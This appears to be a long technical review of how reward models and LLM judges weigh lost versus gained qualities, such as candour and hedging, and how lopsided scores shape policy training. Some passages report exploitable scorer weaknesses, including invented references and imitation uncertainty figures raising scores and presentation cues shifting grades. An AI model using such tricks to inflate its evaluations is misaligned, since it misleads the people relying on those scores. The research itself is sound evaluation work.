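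The researchers tested three reward models with three trained explainers each. Additions succeeded more often than removals in eight of the nine combinations. Averaged over the explainers, additions and removals succeeded 62% and 56% of the time for FsfairX, 56% and 48% for a small member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and 58% and 56% for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork result is the most relevant to current practice because a larger model from that family led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their tests.

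The editor could have produced this gap. He and colleagues had it rewrite each response only once, so any polish it added would help additions succeed and removals fail. They told it not to fix mistakes or make general improvements, which should have limited the polish but may not have eliminated it. Two LLM judges also rated removals slightly lower than additions on how well the edit changed only the intended behaviour. On a 10-point scale, one judge gave removals an average of 9.32 and additions 9.60, and the other gave 9.19 and 9.49.

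He and colleagues print the scores for 15 behaviours. Unlike success rates, these show the size of the changes. For nine of the behaviours, removing the behaviour changed the score more than adding it did. The average change was still larger for additions, at 1.74 points against 1.37 for removals, because of two very large gains by an answer that had claimed a MacBook has four legs. Without those two behaviours, the averages are 1.14 for additions and 1.50 for removals. The examples mix reward models with different scales, and the researchers chose most of them because both edits had worked, so these examples can't show which effect is usually larger.

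One of these examples, a question about why cattle can fly, shows how two edits for the same behaviour can differ. The lower-scoring answer is muddled and seems to say that cattle have wings. The editor made it more direct by putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, which gave the reader a clear answer, and its score rose by 2.73. The higher-scoring answer already opened by saying that cattle cannot fly. The editor made it less direct by moving that statement to the end, which merely delayed the answer, and its score fell by only 1.31.

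He and colleagues also grouped the behaviours that RM-Mistral-7B rewarded in 100 pairs into 15 recurring preferences. One was close to candour: admitting uncertainty, missing information or weak evidence before giving a definite answer. In a separate search for behaviours that might raise an answer's score without improving it, they identified adding precise uncertainty figures, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence" after a simple estimate. Unlike the models that marked down opening hedges in the tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model may therefore reward real candour in some answers, but also an imitation of it.

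*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises and lowers attributes such as length, confidence and hedging to reduce five reward models' dependence on them. As an alternative to RATE's double rewriting, it learns the changes common to all rewrites separately, so that the editor's habits don't count as part of an attribute. But the method represents each attribute as a single direction inside the network, and the final layer converts movement along that direction into score at a constant rate. Equal steps up and down therefore always change the score by the same amount, so the method cannot show whether losing an attribute affects the score more than gaining it.

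### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word, part of a word or another short piece of text, and each vocabulary held about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

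Most answers scored poorly, and a few scored far above the rest. In one model with 3 billion parameters, the average score was −6.8. The best answer, "freedom", scored about 10 points above that, while the worst, a fragment of computer code, scored less than 5 points below it. In all ten models, the scores had a longer tail at the top than at the bottom.

The researchers then used a published list that rates words from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). For each model, they fitted one line to the scores of the positive words and another to the scores of the negative words. The positive line was steeper in eight of the ten models, so a one-point difference in rating changed the score more among positive words. When the prompt asked for the "best thing", the positive line was steeper in nine models. When it asked for the "worst thing", the negative line was steeper on average, but in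 only five individual models.

The models distinguished most finely among words that suited the question. If the user asks for the greatest thing ever, it matters whether the answer is "love" or "nice", but "theft" and "murder" are both wrong. This pattern doesn't fit a simple negativity bias, which would make the line for negative words steeper whatever the question. The steeper slope at the top is also evidence against saturation, at least among answers this short.

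This leads Christian and colleagues to worry that reward models may be too insensitive to differences among harmful answers, because developers usually ask annotators which response is better, not which is worse. They cite an experiment in which people compared a holiday that had strong attractions and strong drawbacks with a blander one. People tended to choose the first holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. Annotators might similarly look for merits when asked for the better response. The token results don't test this, however, because the researchers changed the question put to the reward model, not the one put to its annotators.

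One-word answers also differ from the insomnia pair. Replacing "love" with "theft" changes the whole answer rather than removing one quality and leaving the rest the same. For this prompt, a positive word is mainly a more relevant answer, not a more virtuous one. Reward models learn from full responses and may score single tokens oddly. Common words also tended to score higher, and the fitted lines don't adjust for this. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer token strings, but they built those strings by searching for extreme scores, so they aren't typical of what a policy would write.

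### How training could flatten the score

The Bradley–Terry loss gives a reason to expect saturation in longer answers. If the chosen response in a training pair leads the rejected one by a gap g, the push to widen the gap is how fast the loss falls as g grows:

$$\text{push} = -\frac{d}{dg}\big[-\log \text{sigmoid}(g)\big] = 1-\text{sigmoid}(g)$$

The training push on the score gap is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so a wide gap gets almost no further training. The gap stops growing sooner if annotators disagree. When a share p of them choose the first response, the average push is p − sigmoid(g), where g is the gap, and it reaches zero once the model's predicted share equals p. The shrinking of the push matters most when nearly all annotators agree.

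Suppose a reward model has learned to deduct 3 points from an answer about insomnia for falsely claiming that trials have proved a supplement works. A training pair then compares an answer making that claim with an excellent account of the trials. If the model gives the excellent account no credit beyond avoiding the falsehood, the account already scores 3 points higher, and the training push to widen the gap is only 0.05. The model learns almost nothing from this pair about what makes the account excellent. If the same account is paired with a plain, truthful answer with the same score, the push is 0.5, about ten times as strong. The model will therefore learn merits mostly from pairs in which neither response has a serious fault.

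The formula doesn't produce saturation on its own, because the push depends on the gap between the two responses' scores, not on how good the responses are. In the earlier example, candour had three levels, from ignoring the evidence to describing the trials. If annotators always preferred the more candid answer, and both steps between levels appeared equally often in the data, nothing in training would make the lower step larger than the upper one.

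Suppose that 90% of the pairs compare the lowest level with the middle one, and only 10% compare the middle with the highest. For simplicity, let each gap start at zero and grow at a rate equal to its push times its share of the pairs. When the lower gap reaches 3.0 points, the upper gap is only 0.93. Starting from the middle answer, losing a level of candour would then lower the reward by over three times as much as gaining one would raise it, even though annotators were unanimous about both steps. Reversing the shares would reverse the asymmetry. Training for ten times as long would produce gaps of 5.4 and 3.1, so the ratio would shrink but not disappear.

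Some developers strengthen the push on pairs in which one response is much better than the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss that counts a pair 1, 3 or 10 times, depending on how much better the chosen response is. With a weight of 10, a pair with a gap of 3 gets a push of 0.47, nearly as much as a pair with a weight of 1 and no gap. If the largest differences in the data mostly come from serious faults, as NVIDIA's annotation guidelines would encourage, this weighting would increase the penalties for faults more than the rewards for merits.

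The size of each correction also depends on how similar the two texts look to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that it is at most

$$\big(1-\text{sigmoid}(g)\big)\cdot k\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert$$

where h is the list of numbers from which the last layer calculates a response's score, the double bars measure the distance between two such lists, and k depends on the network. If the lists are nearly identical, the correction is small even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Xie and colleagues confirmed this by grouping pairs with similar gaps. Within each group, the corrections grew with the distance.

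On a standard benchmark, the reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake, were the closest together and received the weakest corrections. The safety pairs, which often set a refusal against a harmful answer, were much farther apart. A reward model could therefore learn to punish a blatant failure well before it learns to reward one sentence about weak evidence. The insomnia pair is ideal for measuring how much candour raises a reward model's score, but a model would learn candour slowly from such pairs. Xie and colleagues corrected the imbalance by giving close pairs more weight, which improved accuracy on the reasoning pairs by over 5%.

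Uneven coverage can make a reward model penalize something that isn't a fault. Christian and colleagues found words for minority groups, such as "homosexual", among the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" prompt. They suggest that these words appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses. Similarly, if caveats appear mostly in vague answers that lose their comparisons, a reward model may learn to penalize them even in a careful answer about a supplement.

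### Training on upgrades and downgrades

Developers can fill gaps in coverage by writing the missing pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then writes an improved version of an answer that is weak on one of these qualities, or a degraded version of an answer that is strong on one. The reward model learns to prefer the better answer in each pair.

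Crome also takes pairs of answers, attaches each pair to an unrelated question, and labels the two answers as tied. If the user asked about car insurance, for example, a clear explanation of a supplement is no better than a confused one. These ties make the reward model less likely to reward features that merely accompany quality, such as length.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on several base models. For a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.1% with ordinary training to 85.5% with Crome. The safety score improved most, from 69.3% to 84.1%. An earlier method of adding training pairs averaged 83.5% but beat Crome on the difficult chat questions, 69.2% to 65.8%. Crome trains on upgrades, downgrades and ties together, so its accuracy scores don't show whether the reward model learned more from gained or lost quality.

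The ratio of upgrades to downgrades could matter because the same language model writes both. Its style appears in the winning response of every upgrade pair and in the losing response of every downgrade pair. With equal numbers of each, training should do little to make the reward model favour or penalise that style. If upgrades outnumber downgrades, the reward model could learn to reward the style itself, or to penalise it in the opposite case. The tied pairs should weaken either tendency, since many of them contain a rewritten answer.

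In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues first train a baseline reward model on the original human preferences, then keep only the new pairs that it ranks wrongly or is unsure about. This filter could also test for asymmetry with little extra work. If it discarded most of the downgrades but kept most of the upgrades, the baseline model would already be recognising lost quality more reliably than gained quality. To rule out the editor as the cause, a researcher would need to use upgrades and downgrades of equal size and compare the share of each that the filter kept within the same prompts.

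## What tests of LLM judges show

Researchers can test an LLM judge by attaching a short note to an answer and seeing how far the grade moves. *Inside the Unfair Judge* did this with language models' answers to 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine and social bias. The researchers made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven cues, such as a claim about who wrote it or what earlier reviewers thought. The cues change the presentation of an answer but not its content. Seven judges scored the answers one at a time, from 1 to 10.

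All seven judges reacted more strongly to the unfavourable cues than to the favourable ones. For GPT-4.1, favourable cues raised the score by 0.02 points on average and unfavourable ones lowered it by 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the rise was 0.24 and the fall was 0.85. For the other five judges, the fall was five to eight times the rise. The researchers compare this to negativity bias in people and think that judges start near a default score and take points off far more readily than they add them.

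A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern, since a judge that already gives most answers 8 or 9 has little room to raise scores. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the unaltered answers an average of 8.46. The researchers therefore also used a strict prompt that reserved scores of 7 or higher for "truly exceptional" answers. The average fell to 5.27, near the middle of the scale, but favourable cues still added almost nothing.

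Lack of room at the top of the scale therefore can't fully explain the gap. But the strict prompt also cut the penalty from 0.75 points to 0.36, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the instructions. The prompt may also have lowered the ceiling instead of removing it. If a judge gives a 7 only to exceptional work, a flattering note is unlikely to raise an answer above 6.

The researchers also examined the internal activations of three of the judges, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They compared activations with and without a cue and extracted the direction in which the cue moved them. Adding this direction to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the penalty with no change to the text. For three unfavourable cues, subtracting it from the activations for an answer containing the cue undid 52% to 62% of the shift in scores. Random directions of the same size had much less effect. This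 is good evidence that the penalty is a specific response to the cue and not noise. It is little evidence on whether losses outweigh gains, because the researchers made each change to the activations as large as they could without disrupting the judge's other scoring, so the changes were not of equal size.

### Which cues produce the gap

The averages hide large differences between cues. This table gives the mean changes in Llama-3.1-8B's score over all nine benchmarks, from a baseline of 5.84.

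| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed refinement | A note claiming careful revision | +0.78 | A note calling it raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Tone | A few scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Terser wording | −0.60 |
| Citations | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
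| Source | The label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | The label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Other reviewers | 96% rated it highly | −0.46 | 19% rated it highly | −1.56 |

For claimed refinement and tone, the gain is larger than the loss. The refinement result is firmer because the gain exceeded the loss on all nine benchmarks. So this judge does not always penalise a bad sign more than it rewards the matching good one.

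Two of the favourable cues lowered scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored answers lower when a note said nearly all earlier reviewers had liked them, perhaps because the note looks like an attempt to influence the grade. The researchers left these two cues out of the favourable averages for the seven judges, but appear to have kept their unfavourable versions in the unfavourable averages. Over all seven cues in the table, the average loss is ten times the average gain (0.70 against 0.07). Without either version of the two cues, it is about twice the gain (0.48 against 0.23). The second comparison seems fairer, because a note that lowers the score does not work as a favourable cue for this judge.

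Even a ratio of two may come from the choice of cues. Calling an author a known extremist is much stronger than calling one an advocate. The source labels look better matched, but capable models wrote the answers, so an unlabelled answer already reads like the work of a model close to GPT-4. The favourable label therefore adds little information, while "GPT-2" contradicts the impression the text gives. Even a judge that weighed favourable and unfavourable information equally would respond more to the surprising label.

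The researchers checked that the cues leave quality unchanged. Graduate students compared original and altered answers for six of the seven cues, and their average ratings were all within 0.06 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But the students saw both versions together, and for most cues they could see that the answers were otherwise identical. The judges saw only one version. The check confirms that the answers are equally good, but not that a person who saw only the altered version would have ignored the cue.

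None of these answers loses a virtue, since quality stays the same. Both versions of a cue add something to a neutral answer, so this tests negativity bias rather than whether judges punish losing a virtue more than they reward gaining it.

The citation cue comes closest to testing candour, and the result is discouraging. A note that no cited source supports the claims resembles the insomnia answer's admission that the evidence is weak. The note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.79 points on average, and by 1.25 on questions about biomedical research. An invented reference had almost no effect on average but raised the score by 0.21 on the biomedical questions. A judge like this might well score the insomnia answer higher without its admission, much as the reward models Fein and colleagues tested preferred answers without an opening hedge.

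### Bad answers that judges accept

LLM judges are often poor at rejecting bad answers, which is surprising given that they deduct so readily. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of programming feedback. The models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models.

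Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*. It is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones is still right about 91% of the time.

Pooling the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. A rule that let any four judges veto a comment rejected 30.9%, which suggests that the judges tend to miss the same mistakes.

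Most older judges also leaned towards marking answers correct. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often judges mark an answer "correct" when they aren't following the intended criteria. The estimate was 69% for GPT-4 and 99% for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, but only 19% for JudgeLM-7B, a small model that specialises in judging.

A judge that barely distinguishes valid comments from invalid ones gives little credit for correcting a mistake and little blame for making one. So this isn't an asymmetry between losing and gaining, although it looks like the opposite of negativity bias.

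Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepting only 83.8% of the valid ones. Signal detection theory separates how well a judge tells good items from bad ones from how readily it accepts items in general. Its usual measure of the first, d′, is the distance between the judge's average underlying ratings of good and bad items, in standard deviations. From these rates, d′ is about 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.08 for a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Gemini may therefore have been no better at recognising bad comments, and just less ready to accept comments of either kind.

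### Missing hedges

A missing caveat is probably harder to catch than a wrong comment, because nothing in the text is false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran the experiment closest to the insomnia pair. They took scientific sentences that claimed exactly what the evidence supported and had a language model edit each one to claim too much.

Some edits widened the *scope* of the claim, for example by changing "some" to "all" or extending a finding to a larger population. Others kept the scope but raised the claim's *strength*, meaning how confidently it was stated. They removed a hedge such as "may", deleted the conditions under which scientists had observed the effect, or added an intensifier such as "substantially". A third group, used as controls, changed only the format, the formality or the order of clauses.

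Three annotators, who did not know which sentence in each pair was the original, then decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed. Chen and colleagues used people because a language model might share the judges' blind spots. The annotators confirmed 246 of the overclaiming edits and 96 of the controls.

Seven judges graded each sentence, and the researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept the verdict the same on at least 90% of the control edits. Otherwise, a judge that changed its verdicts at random would have looked sensitive to overclaiming. On average, the judges correctly kept their verdict on 94.5% of the control edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a sentence overclaim.

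| Edit | What it raises | Edits that changed the verdict | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% | 3.2% |
| Extending to another domain | Scope | 44.5% | 8.8% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% | 4.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Deleting conditions | Strength | 37.9% | 13.0% |
| Adding an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% | 4.3% |
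| Removing a hedge | Strength | 21.0% | 4.2% |

The judges detected the removal of a hedge least often. Overall, they changed their verdict on 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits. All seven judges changed their verdict more often on scope edits, although for one the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

Smaller edits are easier to miss, so Chen and colleagues checked whether size could explain the difference. The median change in length was 5.0% for scope edits and 5.3% for strength edits, so a simple difference in size can't explain the result. Strengthening a quantifier changed the length less than removing a hedge did, yet the judges caught it more than twice as often. The judges also gave slightly higher grades to longer sentences. Scope edits tended to lengthen a sentence and strength edits to shorten it, so this preference should have made overclaims of scope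 harder to catch.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that judges would miss deletions, because a sentence without its hedge still reads fluently and shows no sign that anything was removed. The result for hedges fits this prediction, but the judges caught deleted conditions more often than added intensifiers, even though the intensifiers were visible in the text. Deleted conditions were the largest edits, which may have made them easier to notice.

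Like the flip rates for reward models, these figures show how often an edit mattered, not how many points it took off. They also include changes in either direction, so a judge that preferred the bolder sentence would count as having detected the edit. Chen and colleagues did not repair sentences that originally claimed too much, and judges might detect those repairs more or less often.

A judge could agree with most human votes while missing many changes in what an answer claims. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features, such as length, punctuation and fragments of words, and the classifiers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the benchmark from the first systematic study of LLM judges.

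### Gains and losses of money

The judge never learns in any of these experiments that something has been lost. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, did present outcomes as gains and losses, but of money rather than quality. They asked language models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings are not evidence that the models feel anything.

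When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated gains more intensely only for amounts above about £2.

An earlier test of a model without chat training found the same lean towards gains, so the habit of sounding pleasant that models pick up in later training can't easily explain all of it. Marks and Vollberg suggest another source: positive words are more common than negative ones in the text models learn from.

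The pattern changed when the models could compare outcomes. Marks and Vollberg tested two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, under two further conditions. When the models could see their earlier ratings, GPT-5 nano rated gains more intensely at £1 but losses more intensely above about £10, while Kimi K2.5 showed no clear difference. When the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the gap disappeared for GPT-5 nano, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more intensely. In a second experiment, about share prices, both models rated gains more intensely only when they rated each outcome separately.

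Ratings also leveled off more when models rated each outcome separately. Doubling the amount then made ratings from GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 only about 12% to 15% more intense, but it nearly doubled them when the models rated all the outcomes together. If models grade answers in a similar way, a judge that sees one answer at a time might distinguish good answers from bad ones but give good and very good answers similar scores.

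The nine chat models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. Their loss aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all lower than the average of almost 2 that Brown and colleagues found for people.

These results are only suggestive, because imagining a win of £5 is very different from grading an answer about insomnia. They do count against the assumption that LLM judges must have absorbed loss aversion from human writing. Comparing outcomes tends to bring out loss aversion in people, but in these two models it mostly removed the lean towards gains and produced little loss aversion. So showing a judge both answers may not make it noticeably loss averse, even though it gives the judge a possible reference point.

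### Noticing a fault and deducting for it

A judge can seem harsh in one experiment and lenient in another because an average penalty combines two things. The judge has to notice the fault, and then it has to take points off:

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{share of faults noticed} \times \text{average deduction when noticed}$$

A judge's average penalty for a fault depends on how often it detects the fault and how much it deducts when it does, and the same holds for merits and rewards. Suppose a judge deducts 2 points for each overstatement it detects and adds 1 point for each useful detail it detects, which is a clear negativity bias. If it detects 21% of the overstatements and 60% of the useful details, the average penalty is 0.42 and the average reward is 0.60. A researcher who saw only these averages would conclude that the judge gives more weight to merits. If every fault and merit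 were obvious enough to detect, the average penalty would be 2 and the average reward would be 1.

Most of the cues in *Inside the Unfair Judge* are hard to miss. When a note labels an answer as raw AI output, the judge doesn't have to find the supposed fault, so the change in score mainly reflects how much it deducts. The judge has to find other faults itself. It has to work out that a comment on a student's program is wrong before rejecting it, and compare a sentence with the evidence before marking it down for a missing hedge. The same judge could therefore deduct a lot for a fault identified in a note and nothing for a worse one that it has to find.

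*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) has an example of both within one task. Language models rated the quality of a piece of code and its documentation. When the researchers removed the documentation's description and its account of what the code returns, the documentation's score fell by 0.300 to 0.463, while the code's score changed by less than 0.020. The models were much worse at detecting damage to the code itself. Unlike a missing description, which is visible at a glance, a bug takes reasoning to find.

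A judge may detect a change without treating it as a fault. While preparing their experiment, Chen and colleagues had a language model check whether each edit made a sentence claim more. In an early version, the model rejected all 12 of the strength edits that should have passed, and each time it acknowledged the change but denied that it mattered. A scorer like this would not penalize a missing hedge, and neither would one that failed to detect it. An instruction to look for missing caveats might help a scorer that overlooks them, but one that detects and dismisses them would need an instruction that they matter.

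When a judge scores the versions of one answer with and without a virtue separately, poor detection shrinks the loss and the gain equally. Across different answers, it can make the loss and the gain unequal. A judge may easily detect that an enthusiastic sales pitch says nothing about the evidence, but miss the omission when a researcher deletes the candid statement about the evidence from a measured answer that still sounds careful. Adding candour to the sales pitch would then raise the score more than removing it from the measured answer would lower it, even if the judge deducted the same amount for every omission it detected.

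Researchers could test separately whether a judge notices an omission and how much it deducts for one by having it score each answer twice. The first prompt would be the usual one, and the second would also mention the omission in neutral terms, for example by noting that the answer does not discuss the strength of the evidence. The second score would show how much the judge deducts when it knows about the omission, and comparing the two penalties would give a rough detection rate. Since mentioning a feature also suggests that it matters, some prompts should mention an irrelevant feature as a control. Researchers would need to test merits in the same way.

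Asking the judge afterwards which faults it detected would be simpler but less reliable. It would probably have detected the worst faults most often, so the average deduction for detected faults would overstate the deduction for a typical fault.

Many tests can't show whether judges punish losing a virtue more than they reward gaining it, because the tests change quality in only one direction. Every edit in *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, makes the response worse by cutting off its end, shuffling its sentences, altering its numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences. These edits can show which kinds of damage a judge catches, but the comparison would also need edits that improve responses by a similar amount.

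### Newer judges

Stronger judges seem to be less biased, but not uniformly. GPT-4.1 penalised unfavourable cues the least of the seven judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several.

Chen and colleagues included some more recent models among their judges, mostly small or inexpensive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best at detecting overclaims. It changed its verdict on 62.9% of the scope edits and 50.0% of the strength edits, compared with 36.2% and 14.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 9% of each for Llama 4 Scout. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a sentence again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Its verdicts were steadier than its grades because a small change in a grade often doesn't cross the cut-off.

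None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which probably detect more than Claude Haiku 4.5 does. Better detection wouldn't necessarily make a judge weigh faults and merits more evenly. If a judge deducts more for faults than it adds for merits, detecting more of the hidden faults would make that bias more visible in its scores.

Scores from newer models can also hide changes in quality near the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score 597 clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. Giving GPT-5 30 examples that covered the whole scale did not eliminate the problem.

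If judges of text avoid the ends of the scale in the same way, their scores have even less room to move when an answer loses or gains a virtue than the printed scale allows. This is another reason to test answers from the middle of the scale.

Small changes to the prompt can also change scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) reports that listing the score descriptions in a different order changed GPT-4o's score for 19% to 28% of responses, depending on the dataset and the order. Adding a model answer with a score of 5 changed the score for about 46%. A researcher who measures the removal loss with one prompt and the addition gain with another could therefore find a gap that comes entirely from the prompts.

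## What training does with a lopsided score

Training uses differences between scores to change what the policy writes. If a scorer takes off more for faults than it adds for merits, the policy may learn to avoid mistakes but seldom write anything excellent. The mathematics only partly supports this prediction, and some training methods remove the lopsidedness before it can affect the policy.

### The best policy for a given score

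Developers usually look for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving response y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the derivative r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

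$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_0)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_0)}{\beta}$$

Suppose candid insomnia answers all score 1 point more than bare ones, and β is 1. The best policy then has 2.7 times the reference model's odds of giving a candid answer. If the reference model admits the weak evidence 30% of the time, the policy does so 54% of the time. If the reference model's rate is 70%, the policy's is 86%. Treating the point as a penalty for leaving out the admission instead of a reward for including it doesn't change these results, because adding a constant to every score changes only Z.

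Differences between prompts still matter. In the earlier example, candour was worth 3.0 points in a medical answer and 0.2 in a recipe. If the reference model is candid in 80% of its answers to each medical prompt and 20% of its answers to each recipe prompt, the removal loss is 2.44 and the addition gain is 0.76. With β at 1, training raises candour from 80% to 98.8% in medical answers and from 20% to 23.4% in recipes. If the starting rates are swapped, the removal loss is 0.76 and the addition gain is 2.44. Candour then rises from 20% to 83.4% in medical answers and from 80% to 83.0% in recipes. Both cases use the same reward model and start with half the answers candid, but the policy ends up candid 61% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. This is because a large addition gain means that the quality is missing where it would raise the score most.

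### Three levels of quality

Saturation can matter even on a single prompt. In an answer about insomnia, ignoring the evidence is a lapse in candour, calling it weak is adequate, and explaining that the trials were small and short is excellent. Suppose the reference model writes 20% lapses, 60% adequate answers and 20% excellent ones, and β is 1. The table applies the formula to three sets of scores. In each set, an excellent answer scores 4 points more than a lapse, and only the adequate answer's position between them differs.

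| Scores for lapse, adequate, excellent | Lapse | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| −3, 0, 1 (faults weigh more) | 0.9% | 52.0% | 47.1% |
| −2, 0, 2 (balanced) | 1.3% | 28.5% | 70.2% |
| −1, 0, 3 (merits weigh more) | 1.6% | 12.8% | 85.6% |

Training on any of the three scores nearly eliminates lapses. Even a mild penalty is enough, because excellent answers gain so much probability that little is left for anything else. The scores differ much more in how far they increase the share of excellent answers. The fault-heavy score leaves more than half the answers merely adequate, and its lapse rate is less than half a percentage point lower than the balanced score's.

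The penalty matters more when the reference model rarely writes an excellent answer. If the model starts with 20% lapses, 79% adequate answers and 1% excellent ones, training on the fault-heavy score leaves 1.2% lapses, and training on the merit-heavy score leaves 6.9%. But the fault-heavy policy is very bland, with 95.5% adequate answers and only 3.3% excellent ones, compared with 18.9% excellent answers from the merit-heavy policy. A developer therefore has to choose between avoiding failures and encouraging the best answers when the model seldom does something well, but mostly doesn't when the model already does it well a fifth of the time.

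These calculations assume that training reaches the optimum with β at 1. Developers usually set β much lower, typically between 0.001 and 0.05 according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). At 0.05, a gap of one point multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so the best policy under any of the three scores would almost always write the excellent answer. With a penalty this weak, lopsidedness affects the policy mainly through the path training takes and when the developer stops it.

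Training produces excellent answers more slowly with the fault-heavy score. At the start, the policy's answers average −0.4 on this score, so an adequate answer is 0.4 points above average and training makes it more likely. Under the balanced score, an adequate answer is exactly average. Once the lapses have gone, the fault-heavy score separates adequate from excellent by 1 point and the balanced score by 2, so the fault-heavy score pushes half as strongly towards excellence. A developer who stops early could therefore get a blander policy from the fault-heavy score, even though both runs were converging on the same policy.

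### Ranking and normalising

Some methods ignore the size of the gaps between scores. In *best-of-n* selection, the developer samples n responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so stretching or flattening the score doesn't change which response is kept. With four samples from the first reference model above, the selected response is excellent 59.0% of the time, adequate 40.8% and a lapse 0.2%, whichever of the three scores the developer uses.

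The exception is when several scores are added together, because flattening each score first can change which response has the highest total. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this by choosing among up to 191 samples per prompt. The chosen response improved on the starting model in both of the qualities being scored more often when they summed the flattened scores than when they used a weighted sum of the raw scores.

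Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, can also discard a lopsided score, though less obviously. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response. These are the advantages in groups of eight under the fault-heavy score of −3, 0 and 1:

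| Group of eight | Lapse | Each adequate answer | Excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lapse, seven adequate | −2.65 | +0.38 | none in group |
| One excellent, seven adequate | none in group | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| One of each, six adequate | −2.52 | +0.23 | +1.15 |

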